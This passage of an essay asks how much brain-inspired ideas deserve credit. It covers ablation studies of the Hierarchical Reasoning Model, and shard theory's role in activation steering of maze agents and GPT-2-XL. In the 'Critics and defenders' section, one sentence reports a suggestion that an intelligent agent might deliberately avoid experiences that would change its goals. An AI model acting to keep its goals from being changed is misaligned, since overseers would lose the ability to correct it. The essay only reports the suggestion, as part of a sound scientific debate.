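In the mouse cortex, participation ratios are about 2.25 times as large in higher areas as in lower ones. In the trained HRM, the slow module's ratio was 89.95, which is 2.98 times the fast module's 30.22. Before training, the two were almost equal. Wang and colleagues wrote that the model had "discovered a fundamental organizational principle", though they also called the evidence correlational.

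This is weak support for the debt to the brain. One of the two modules was likely to end up with the higher ratio, and by chance it would be the slow one half the time. The design did not imply a factor of 2.25 in advance, and 2.98 is about a third larger. A simpler explanation for the slow module's higher ratio is that the model's answer comes from that module's state, and the answers to different Sudokus differ in many ways. This would also explain why the slow module's ratio grew when Wang and colleagues included more puzzles, while the fast module's did not.

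### ARC Prize's tests

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published its own tests in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent on 100 hidden tasks. The drop of nine points was at the high end of the normal range, but a model that had merely overfitted the public tasks might have fallen to 10 percent or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 percent.

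The team then ran several *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much that part affects performance. They replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size and kept the rest of the system, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings.

The outer loop mattered much more. Refining the first answer once raised the score by 13 points, and eight loops doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 loops but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one.

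HRM's training data included the example pairs from the 400 evaluation tasks, but not the answers it had to produce. When ARC Prize trained it on these examples alone, without the 560 other tasks, it still scored 31 percent. Most of its ability therefore came from training on the tasks it would be tested on. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu had scored about 20 percent in a similar way, with a network of only 76,000 parameters that trained on one task at a time. Their method was based on the theory of data compression and did not draw on ideas about the brain.

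HRM also receives an identifier for each puzzle in place of the puzzle's other examples, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier was not in its training data. Its designers told ARC Prize that supplying the examples directly had worked well on larger datasets, but that identifiers did much better on the small ARC collection. This is a reasonable defence of the identifiers, but it does not affect the comparison with the transformer.

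### A smaller model without the biology

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung thought that the biological arguments made it hard to tell which parts of HRM helped and why. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the *Tiny Recursive Model* (TRM), which has one two-layer network instead of HRM's two four-layer networks. The paper treats the slow module's state as the current answer and the fast module's state as the working that led to it. TRM updates its working six times, then its answer once. Training backpropagates through all seven updates, so it doesn't need the states to reach a fixed point.

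The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved. Self-attention is the part of a transformer that lets each square of a grid use information from the other squares.

| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with self-attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
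| TRM without self-attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

On Sudoku, giving TRM two separate networks lowered its score from 87.4 to 82.4 percent. Going back to the one-step gradient lowered it to 56.5 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried a version that kept updating until it reached a fixed point, as the theorem requires. It trained more slowly and did worse.

TRM still has something like HRM's two speeds, because it updates its intermediate reasoning more often than its answer. Keeping both states also helps, as versions with one state and seven states scored lower, at 71.9 and 77.6 percent. But Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the two states by saying that the model needs to store both its answer and how it got there, which someone could have worked out without studying the cortex.

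### Where the fixed point fails

Ren and Liu (2026) tested the fixed-point assumption directly in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*. When HRM solved a hard Sudoku like those in its training data, it kept the correct answer through the remaining passes, as the theory requires. But when given grids with only one row or one square missing, it stayed on the correct answer only about 75 percent of the time, and sometimes it never found the one missing digit.

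They suggest that HRM was trained on too few nearly finished puzzles. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles fixed these failures and raised the score on hard Sudoku from 55.0 to 59.9 percent.

HRM can also settle at a wrong fixed point. On many hard puzzles its error hardly changed for several passes and then suddenly disappeared, while on others it stayed at a wrong answer. Ren and Liu call this guessing. They gave the model more guesses by relabelling the digits and using ten versions of the model saved during training, then took a vote among the answers. Combined with the easier training puzzles, this raised the score to 96.9 percent.

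HRM trained fairly well even though the argument for its training method was unsound, much as batch normalization worked without stabilizing the inputs. In HRM's case, though, the mistaken argument did harm, because it made the one-step gradient look almost as good as the exact one.

Besides the brain and the theorem, diffusion models offered another route to this shortcut. These models generate images by removing noise in stages, and Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the shortcut closely resembles how they are trained. A diffusion model learns to get from a noisy image to a clean one without backpropagating through the earlier stages. HRM similarly learns to get from an unfinished solution to the right answer.

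### What an ablation measures

The points lost in an ablation measure the missing part's share of the credit only if the parts contribute independently. The following table uses more exact figures from ARC Prize's tests, as quoted by Jolicoeur-Martineau. The top-left figure is approximate because ARC Prize says only that the two models were level with one loop.

| ARC-AGI-1 score | One loop | Many loops |
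|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | about 19% | 35.7% |
| HRM's two modules | 19% | 39.0% |

The two modules add nothing with one loop but 3.3 points with many, so the credit they get depends on whether we add them to the transformer before or after the loop. The loop adds about 17 points to the transformer and 20 to HRM. Averaging over the two orders gives the loop about 18 of the 20 points and the modules about 2.

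Interactions are much stronger in TRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau undid seven of TRM's changes to HRM, one at a time, and the losses on Sudoku add up to 79 points. If the effects were independent, undoing all seven changes would leave a score of 8.4 percent, but HRM, which has the older version of all seven, scores 55.0 percent. Restoring the one-step gradient lowered TRM's score by 30.9 points, but that doesn't mean it explains 30.9 points of the 32.4-point gap between the two models.

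Replacing one part of a model often changes something else too. ARC Prize's transformer had as many parameters as HRM but used less computation, so the two modules may account for less than the full 5-point gap. Giving TRM two networks doubled its parameters from 5 million to 10 million. A version with a single network of 10 million parameters scored only 79.5 percent, and Jolicoeur-Martineau thinks that bigger networks overfit the 1,000 training puzzles. The two-network version's drop to 82.4 percent may therefore be due to its size, so it is poor evidence that separate modules are harmful in themselves.

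Removing an essential part can also give a misleading result. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, studied one trained copy of TRM and found that it solved no puzzles when they gave it the wrong identifiers. TRM needs the identifier to know which rule to apply, but the identifier doesn't account for the whole score. Their other results were less extreme. TRM normally answers 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes a vote, which raised its score from 29.25 to 40 percent.

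Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that TRM scored 38.25 percent after its first recursion step and 40.5 percent after its last. Recursion therefore seems almost unnecessary once the model is trained, like the caloric fluid in Carnot's proof. But they shortened the process only after training, and they note that recursion may still have helped the model learn a good first step. ARC Prize's tests of HRM's outer loop suggest the same.

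### Crediting the brain for recurrence

Supporters of the brain-inspired account have a good reply. Recurrence was one of the three features Wang and colleagues originally listed, so nobody added it after the ablations to save the theory. The outer loop made the largest difference in ARC Prize's tests, and HRM beat the transformer at several loop counts. HRM also led to TRM, a better model. ARC Prize (2025) gave *Less is More* its top paper award and described TRM as building on HRM, and the winning entry in that year's contest used components based on TRM. The brain therefore deserves historical credit for TRM, even though TRM left out the biology.

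But engineers already had this kind of loop. The Universal Transformer, published in 2018, passed its data repeatedly through the same layers and had a learned rule for when to stop. Wang and colleagues, who cite it, argued that earlier recurrent networks settled too soon and stopped making progress, and that HRM's slow module prevented this by repeatedly giving the fast module a new starting point. This claim is more specific than saying that recurrence helps, and later tests count against it. When Ge and colleagues removed the slow module and doubled the layers in the fast one, the model did about as well on Sudoku and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

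In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) also found that recurrent transformers with a single state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku, and one did slightly better. Models without repeated refinement did much worse. In HRM itself, the modules did not keep the roles their designers had given them. On Sudoku, the developing solution was mainly in the slow module's state, and freezing the fast module's state had almost no effect. On mazes, the fast module's state carried the unfinished path. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced that state with one from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 points in all but the earliest passes.

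How much credit the brain gets therefore depends on how broadly we describe its contribution. Let F be the view that the brain is a good guide to designing networks that reason, and suppose F has a probability of 0.5. The broad hypothesis is that such networks benefit from going over a problem repeatedly. Suppose this has a probability of 0.9 if F is true and 0.8 if F is false. The second figure is high because the Universal Transformer already gave engineers a reason to expect the benefit. Even a proof of the hypothesis would then raise the probability of F only to about 0.53.

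The narrow hypothesis is that these networks need separate fast and slow modules. Suppose it has a probability of 0.4 if F is true but only 0.05 if F is false, because few people would think of it without the brain as a model. Proving it would have raised the probability of F to about 0.89. If the ablations show that it is false, the probability of F falls to about 0.39. Combining both results, treated as independent, gives F a probability of about 0.42. The brain-inspired account is right about recurrence, but this adds little support for it because other accounts agree.

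ARC Prize used an even broader description when it called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". It applied the term to TRM, to programs that evolve by trial and error, and to language models that check their own reasoning. At this level of generality, evolution would deserve as much credit as the brain.

### Later models

HRM's designers have kept both the architecture and their explanation for it. In a press release from the launch, Sapient Intelligence (2025), founder Guan Wang said the company had started with the brain because "nature has already spent billions of years perfecting it". Fortune (2025) reported in November, three months after ARC Prize's tests, that Wang and co-founder William Chen believed HRM could surpass transformers entirely. The comparison is a little odd, since both of HRM's modules are transformers. Fortune also reported that they developed HRM at Tsinghua's laboratory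 for brain-inspired intelligence, which supports their claim that they started with the brain.

Sapient Intelligence has since built *HRM-Text-1B*, a language model with about a billion parameters that still works at two speeds. *Mimir* (2026) describes another language model with this architecture, but classifies it as a looped transformer, the broader family of models that reuse the same layers. Its training relies less on the fixed-point shortcut, because it soon backpropagates through five updates instead of two. To find out whether these larger models need two speeds, someone would have to train a single-module looped transformer on the same text with the same amount of computation.

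## Shard theory and activation steering

Shard theory, like the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, began with ideas about the brain. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that people have many separate drives, shaped by past rewards, that become active in particular situations. They expected AI systems trained with rewards to develop similarly. In early 2023 Turner's team looked for such drives in a small network that solves mazes, and found that they could change its behaviour by subtracting a list of numbers from its activations while it ran. This technique, now called *activation steering*, also worked on language models. Turner says that he would not have tried it without shard theory, but other researchers developed much the same technique from other ideas.

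### Drives shaped by reward

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Training then changes the network so that it repeats the rewarded actions more often in similar situations. Pope and Turner argue that the agent won't necessarily end up pursuing reward itself, because a reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. A *shard* is a set of computations that similar past rewards have strengthened and that similar situations activate.

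Shard theory's standard example is a baby who likes juice. The sweet taste strengthens whatever led the baby to drink, such as reaching for a pouch. After many such rewards the baby has a juice shard, which affects its behaviour mainly when juice is nearby. The shard does no planning itself, but LawrenceC explains in a summary and critique of the theory that it can also influence the baby's plans, for example by bringing a memory of juice to mind.

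*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) restates the theory as two claims that researchers could check by looking inside a network. The network should contain fairly separate circuits, each producing a behaviour that training rewarded, and these circuits should compete to determine the next action. The post also describes two alternatives. The network might instead contain competing interpretations of what it sees and then choose one action. Or it might be "one big circuit", in which every reward changes everything slightly and no part corresponds to a drive.

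### The cheese vector

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained a network with 3.5 million weights to move a mouse through mazes. The mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which during training was always within the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Turner and four colleagues report that when the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed towards the top right.

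The team studied mazes with a fork, where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. Turner had predicted from shard theory that the mouse would be more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for path length. An agent that only tried to reach its reward quickly would respond to path length alone. The first analysis confirmed the prediction. Four measures of distance together predicted the mouse's choice 83 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for always guessing that it would get the cheese. But in a second set of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance did not improve the predictions in some versions of the analysis. The result was therefore unclear for the only behavioural experiment Turner had proposed before the project began.

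The team then changed the network's *activations*, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an input. They recorded the activations about halfway through the network for a picture of a maze with cheese and for the same picture without it, then subtracted the second set from the first.

Suppose three of the activations are 4, 7 and 2 with cheese, and 4, 3 and 1 without it. The differences are 0, 4 and 1. When the mouse has moved and the three activations are 5, 6 and 3, the computer subtracts the differences to get 5, 2 and 2, and the rest of the network uses those values. The real cheese vector contained 32,768 such differences.

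The team calculated the vector with the mouse at its starting square, then subtracted that vector at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the cheese path at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse could still find its way, and usually went towards the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its movements incoherent, so the vector's effect did not come from disrupting the network in general.

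### Seeing cheese or seeking it

If the vector represented a general attraction to cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often, but adding it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze also rarely worked in another unless the cheese was in nearly the same place. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector made the network treat the cheese's location as empty. Adding it would then do little, because the network already detected the cheese there.

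The network's activations at this stage form 128 grids, called channels, and the team found 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. In channel 55, positive values normally appeared where the cheese was. Setting a single value elsewhere in the channel to 5.5 often drew the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze, though less reliably in some parts of the maze.

A reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the whole chain of computations that draws the mouse to the cheese, including channel 55. This definition is reasonable, but it makes the result a weaker test of shard theory, because a mouse with the single goal of reaching cheese would also go to the wrong place if something changed its belief about where the cheese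 was.

### From cheese to weddings

A colleague pointed out that if the technique was general, it should work for more than cheese. Turner had already failed to find other vectors in January, and gave his next idea a 30 percent chance of working. He subtracted the activations for an ordinary maze from those for the same maze with an added path to the top-right corner. Adding the difference drew the mouse to the corner, and he could combine this vector with the cheese vector. Turner also gave an 80 percent probability that the cheese vector would work on at least 7 of 14 other networks from Langosco's group. It worked on 13, though one was borderline. The remaining network had seen cheese only in the corner square during training, and never went out of its way to reach it.

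The team next tried GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion weights, using pairs of words instead of pairs of pictures. One pair in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) was "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each word, subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by 5, and added the result near the start of the network while the model processed a new prompt. The model then wrote more affectionate text.

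The team made another vector by subtracting the model's activations for a blank space from its activations for the word "weddings". They measured its effect using *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives the words of a text higher probabilities. The vector reduced perplexity on sentences about weddings to 0.875 of its normal value and barely changed it on unrelated sentences (0.994). Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence reduced perplexity by a similar amount on the wedding sentences (0.890) but raised it on the unrelated ones (1.132), so the vector did not simply act like an extra word in the prompt.

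The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model write French and did not find one. They also could not use a vector to give the model a rule about what to write after the word "goose".

The technique's original name was "algebraic value editing". According to *ActAdd Steering Language Models without Optimization*, the team renamed it "activation addition" because the old name was more "theory-laden". One reader had objected that nobody knows what a model's values are.

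### Turner's forecasts

When a reader of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* asked how the work related to shard theory, Turner wrote that without the theory he "would not have tried this project or its interventions". But he had not yet done "deep credit assignment", which he thought would depend on the predictions and reasoning he had recorded in advance. That is a good standard because it avoids the hindsight problem Kerr raised.

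On Turner's account, shard theory deserves historical credit for the project. It deserves less credit for the cheese vector itself, because Turner got the idea of subtracting activations from earlier work on a "truth vector".

Turner recorded probabilities for three broader claims and revised them twice:

| Claim about the technique | First forecast | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
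| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It works at least as well as an earlier, more complicated way of editing a game-playing agent | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly change a language model's values without retraining | 60% | 35% | 65% |

He lowered the language-model forecast because other vectors had failed in the maze. He raised it after getting further results and learning about related work by other people, so the final 65 percent partly reflected other ways of arriving at the technique.

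In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its language model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner returned to the discussion to "claim the points I earned here". He wrote that he had been "extremely prescient", because he had given the 60 percent forecast after seeing the cheese vector work on only a few mazes. He also said he had made the forecast well before anyone had used steering vectors on language models. That is not quite right, because Nishant Subramani and colleagues had done so in 2022, and Turner's GPT-2-XL paper cites them. His team's contribution was to calculate the vectors by subtraction.

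As with Mendeleev, a successful forecast is evidence of the forecaster's judgment. Consider Turner's forecasts of 30 percent for the second maze vector, 80 percent for the other networks and 65 percent for language models. All three events happened, if we count the GPT-2-XL results as a success. Treating them as independent, the probability Turner gave to this outcome was:

0.30 × 0.80 × 0.65 ≈ 0.16

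Someone who gave each event a 50 percent chance would have given the outcome a probability of 0.125. Turner's likelihood ratio against this forecaster is only about 1.25, mainly because he doubted the second vector. Against a sceptic who gave each event 20 percent, it would be about 20. Turner recalls that many colleagues were incredulous, but his record is impressive only if their forecasts were much lower than his.

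The language-model forecast was also open to interpretation, since a model that writes more about weddings has not necessarily changed its values. When Turner invited readers to make their own forecasts about language models, he said the team's "qualitative judgment" would decide the outcomes.

None of these three forecasts tests shard theory directly. Turner gave the original 60 percent after the cheese vector had worked, so he may have been extrapolating from that success. The prediction about straight-line distance was a better test, because he had derived it from the theory before seeing any results.

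### Other routes to steering

Researchers had been adding and subtracting concepts for years. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained networks that represented each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave a result close to the numbers for "queen".

In 2016 Tom White used a similar method on faces. He averaged a network's representations of smiling faces, subtracted the average for unsmiling faces, and called the result a smile vector. Adding it to another face made it smile. It could also make the face look less masculine, because women smiled more often in the photographs, so White had to balance the two groups. Turner's maze pictures avoided this problem because they differed only in the cheese.

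Subramani and colleagues found each vector by optimization, starting with random numbers and adjusting them until a small version of GPT-2 produced a chosen sentence when the vector was added to its activations. They could change the sentiment of a sentence by adding and subtracting these vectors. Other researchers found directions in activations that distinguished true statements from false ones, and in 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used such directions to make a model answer more truthfully.

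In October 2023, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere published a broader approach called representation engineering. The vgel.me post *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* describes its "control vectors", which people can use to detect a concept in a model's activations or to strengthen it. It also mentions the similar work on GPT-2-XL from May 2023.

Golden Gate Claude came from *dictionary learning*, which trains a second network to break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then look at what activates each direction. Anthropic found one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and kept it at a high value. Turner starts with a concept and looks for its direction, while dictionary learning finds the directions first. Golden Gate Claude therefore supports Turner's forecast that adding to activations could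 change a language model, but is weaker evidence for his way of finding what to add.

None of these routes needed shard theory, much as Dirac did not need Sommerfeld's orbits. A more recent paper, *Transmuting prompts into weights*, derives steering vectors from how a transformer processes its prompt. It shows that a piece of text has the same effect as a change in the model's weights, and condenses this effect into reusable "thought vectors".

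### Drives or directions

The idea behind most of these routes is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that networks store concepts as directions. If it is true, a set of activations h is approximately a sum:

h = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃ + …

Each v is the direction for one concept, and each s is how strongly that concept is present. If two inputs differ only in the first concept, subtracting their activations leaves only a multiple of v₁. Adding this multiple to other activations strengthens the concept there. The method for steering follows almost directly from this, provided that the later layers respond to the change.

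This argument doesn't involve drives or rewards. GPT-2-XL learned by predicting text, without reinforcement learning, so its wedding vector is an especially poor test of a theory about how rewards shape behaviour.

The best argument for a connection comes from Julian Schulz, whom Turner's team quoted. If an agent had one fixed goal, that goal would be part of its weights, and changing its activations should not replace it. But if the agent has several drives and the situation determines which is active, its activations must contain information about the active drive. Shard theory therefore gives a reason to expect that steering can switch drives on and off. However, the activations of an agent with one goal also contain its beliefs about its situation, and changing those beliefs can redirect it too.

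The next table compares what the two ideas imply about the main results.

| Result | Several drives, activated by the situation | Concepts stored as directions |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others | Expected | No prediction |
| Cheese that is close in a straight line attracts the mouse more (mixed evidence) | Predicted in advance | No prediction |
| Subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse ignore the cheese | Expected | Expected |
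| The vector works only for cheese in nearly the same place | No clear prediction | Expected if it means "cheese here" |
| The wedding vector makes GPT-2-XL write about weddings | No clear prediction | Expected |

The best evidence for shard theory is in the first two rows, which involve no steering, but even this has another possible explanation. One reader suggested that the mouse might have a single goal with several terms, such as a score for moving up and to the right plus a bonus for cheese. Such a mouse could also choose the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

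### Critics and defenders

Some critics doubt that shard theory is specific enough to test. One argued that its supporters had mostly developed a language for stating theories, and could often replace "shard" with "value" and lose very little. Turner agreed that calling it a theory may have been a mistake, because it did not yet make precise predictions. But he thought it made informal ones, for example that an agent would competently pursue different things in different situations. The maze results fit that prediction well.

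LawrenceC's more substantial objection is that as training covers more tasks, it should increasingly favour agents that aim at the reward itself. Reinforcement learning selects for agents that get high rewards. A simple agent can get them by following a rule that happens to match the reward, such as "go right" in a game where the coin is always on the right, but fewer such rules work across all tasks as more are added.

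In the discussion below the post, a defender replied that agents often fail to maximize reward even during training. If a glitch in a video game gave an enormous reward for an exact sequence of 300 moves, an agent that never tried the sequence would never learn to seek that reward, because training can only strengthen what the agent has done. Another participant added that an intelligent agent might deliberately avoid experiences that would change its goals, as people avoid addictive drugs.

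The maze network is some evidence for the defenders' view. It reached the cheese almost every time in training but did not learn to pursue cheese everywhere. However, the cheese was always in one region during training, which made a simple rule unusually successful. LawrenceC's argument is about agents with much broader training, so this experiment provides little evidence for or against it.

Evidence about separate circuits is also mixed. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* notes that the circuits in one well-studied image-recognition network were closely intertwined, while researchers had found more separate ones in transformers. A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found that an agent with several targets selected among them by marking regions of the maze rather than by developing a specialised channel for each. A shard does not need its own channel, but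 this result makes the simplest picture, in which each drive has one, less likely.

### Where steering fails

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports that many behaviours hardly respond to steering at any layer or strength, and that some vectors have the opposite of the intended effect. Steering can also make a model's answers worse, in some cases by as much as halving the computation used to train it would. But vectors that work in one setting tend to work in others, so a small test can show whether a vector is worth using.

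*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated why steering vectors are unreliable, using 36 sets of questions about a language model's behaviour and personality. Researchers usually calculate a steering vector by averaging the differences in activations from many pairs of examples. Braun found that steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions.

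Suppose each difference consists of two numbers. If one pair of examples gives (1, 0) and another gives (0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.9, 0.3), which points roughly the same way as both. If the second pair gives (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the average is (0.1, 0.3), which is about a third as long as either difference and points about 72 degrees away from each, so it represents neither example well. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

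Goodfire's *Manifold steering* gives an example of a concept that needs more than one direction. When Llama-3.1 8B answers questions about days of the week, its activations for the seven days form a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday, about 154 degrees away. Therefore, no single vector can represent "one day later".

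These failures count against the strong claim that networks store every concept as one direction. They are only weak evidence against shard theory, because a drive could be real without being a single direction in the activations. That also means successful steering cannot be strong evidence for the theory.

### An experiment to separate the theories

A better test would separate seeking cheese from detecting it. Researchers could train a mouse in mazes with red or blue walls. In red mazes, the mouse would earn a reward for reaching the cheese. In blue mazes, it would earn it for reaching a coin, and the cheese would mark the correct turn at a fork. The network would therefore have to detect cheese in both kinds of maze.

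The researchers would then look for a part of the network they could remove to stop the mouse seeking cheese in red mazes, and see how the mouse behaved in blue ones.

| Account of the network | Expected behaviour after removing the part |
|---|---|
| Separate drives | The mouse ignores cheese in red mazes but still uses it as a signpost in blue ones |
| Separate interpretations of what it sees | The mouse stops responding to cheese in both kinds of maze |
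| One big circuit | Anything that stops cheese-seeking also damages other abilities |

They could also test the idea of a single goal with several terms by putting both cheese and a coin in mazes with walls of intermediate shades. Shard theory predicts that the mouse will choose cheese more often as the walls become redder, because those mazes are more like the ones where cheese earned a reward. A mouse with a fixed score for each object would make the same choice at the same distances, whatever the colour of the walls. For a fair test, supporters of each account would have to write down their predictions before seeing the results, including the expected size of the colour effect.

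The same mazes could make steering a useful test of shard theory. The researchers would calculate a cheese vector in a red maze and subtract it in blue mazes with the cheese in the same position. If the mouse missed its turn, the subtraction probably removed its ability to detect the cheese. If the subtraction stopped the mouse seeking cheese in red mazes but the mouse still used the cheese as a signpost in blue ones, that would be much better evidence for a separate cheese-seeking drive.
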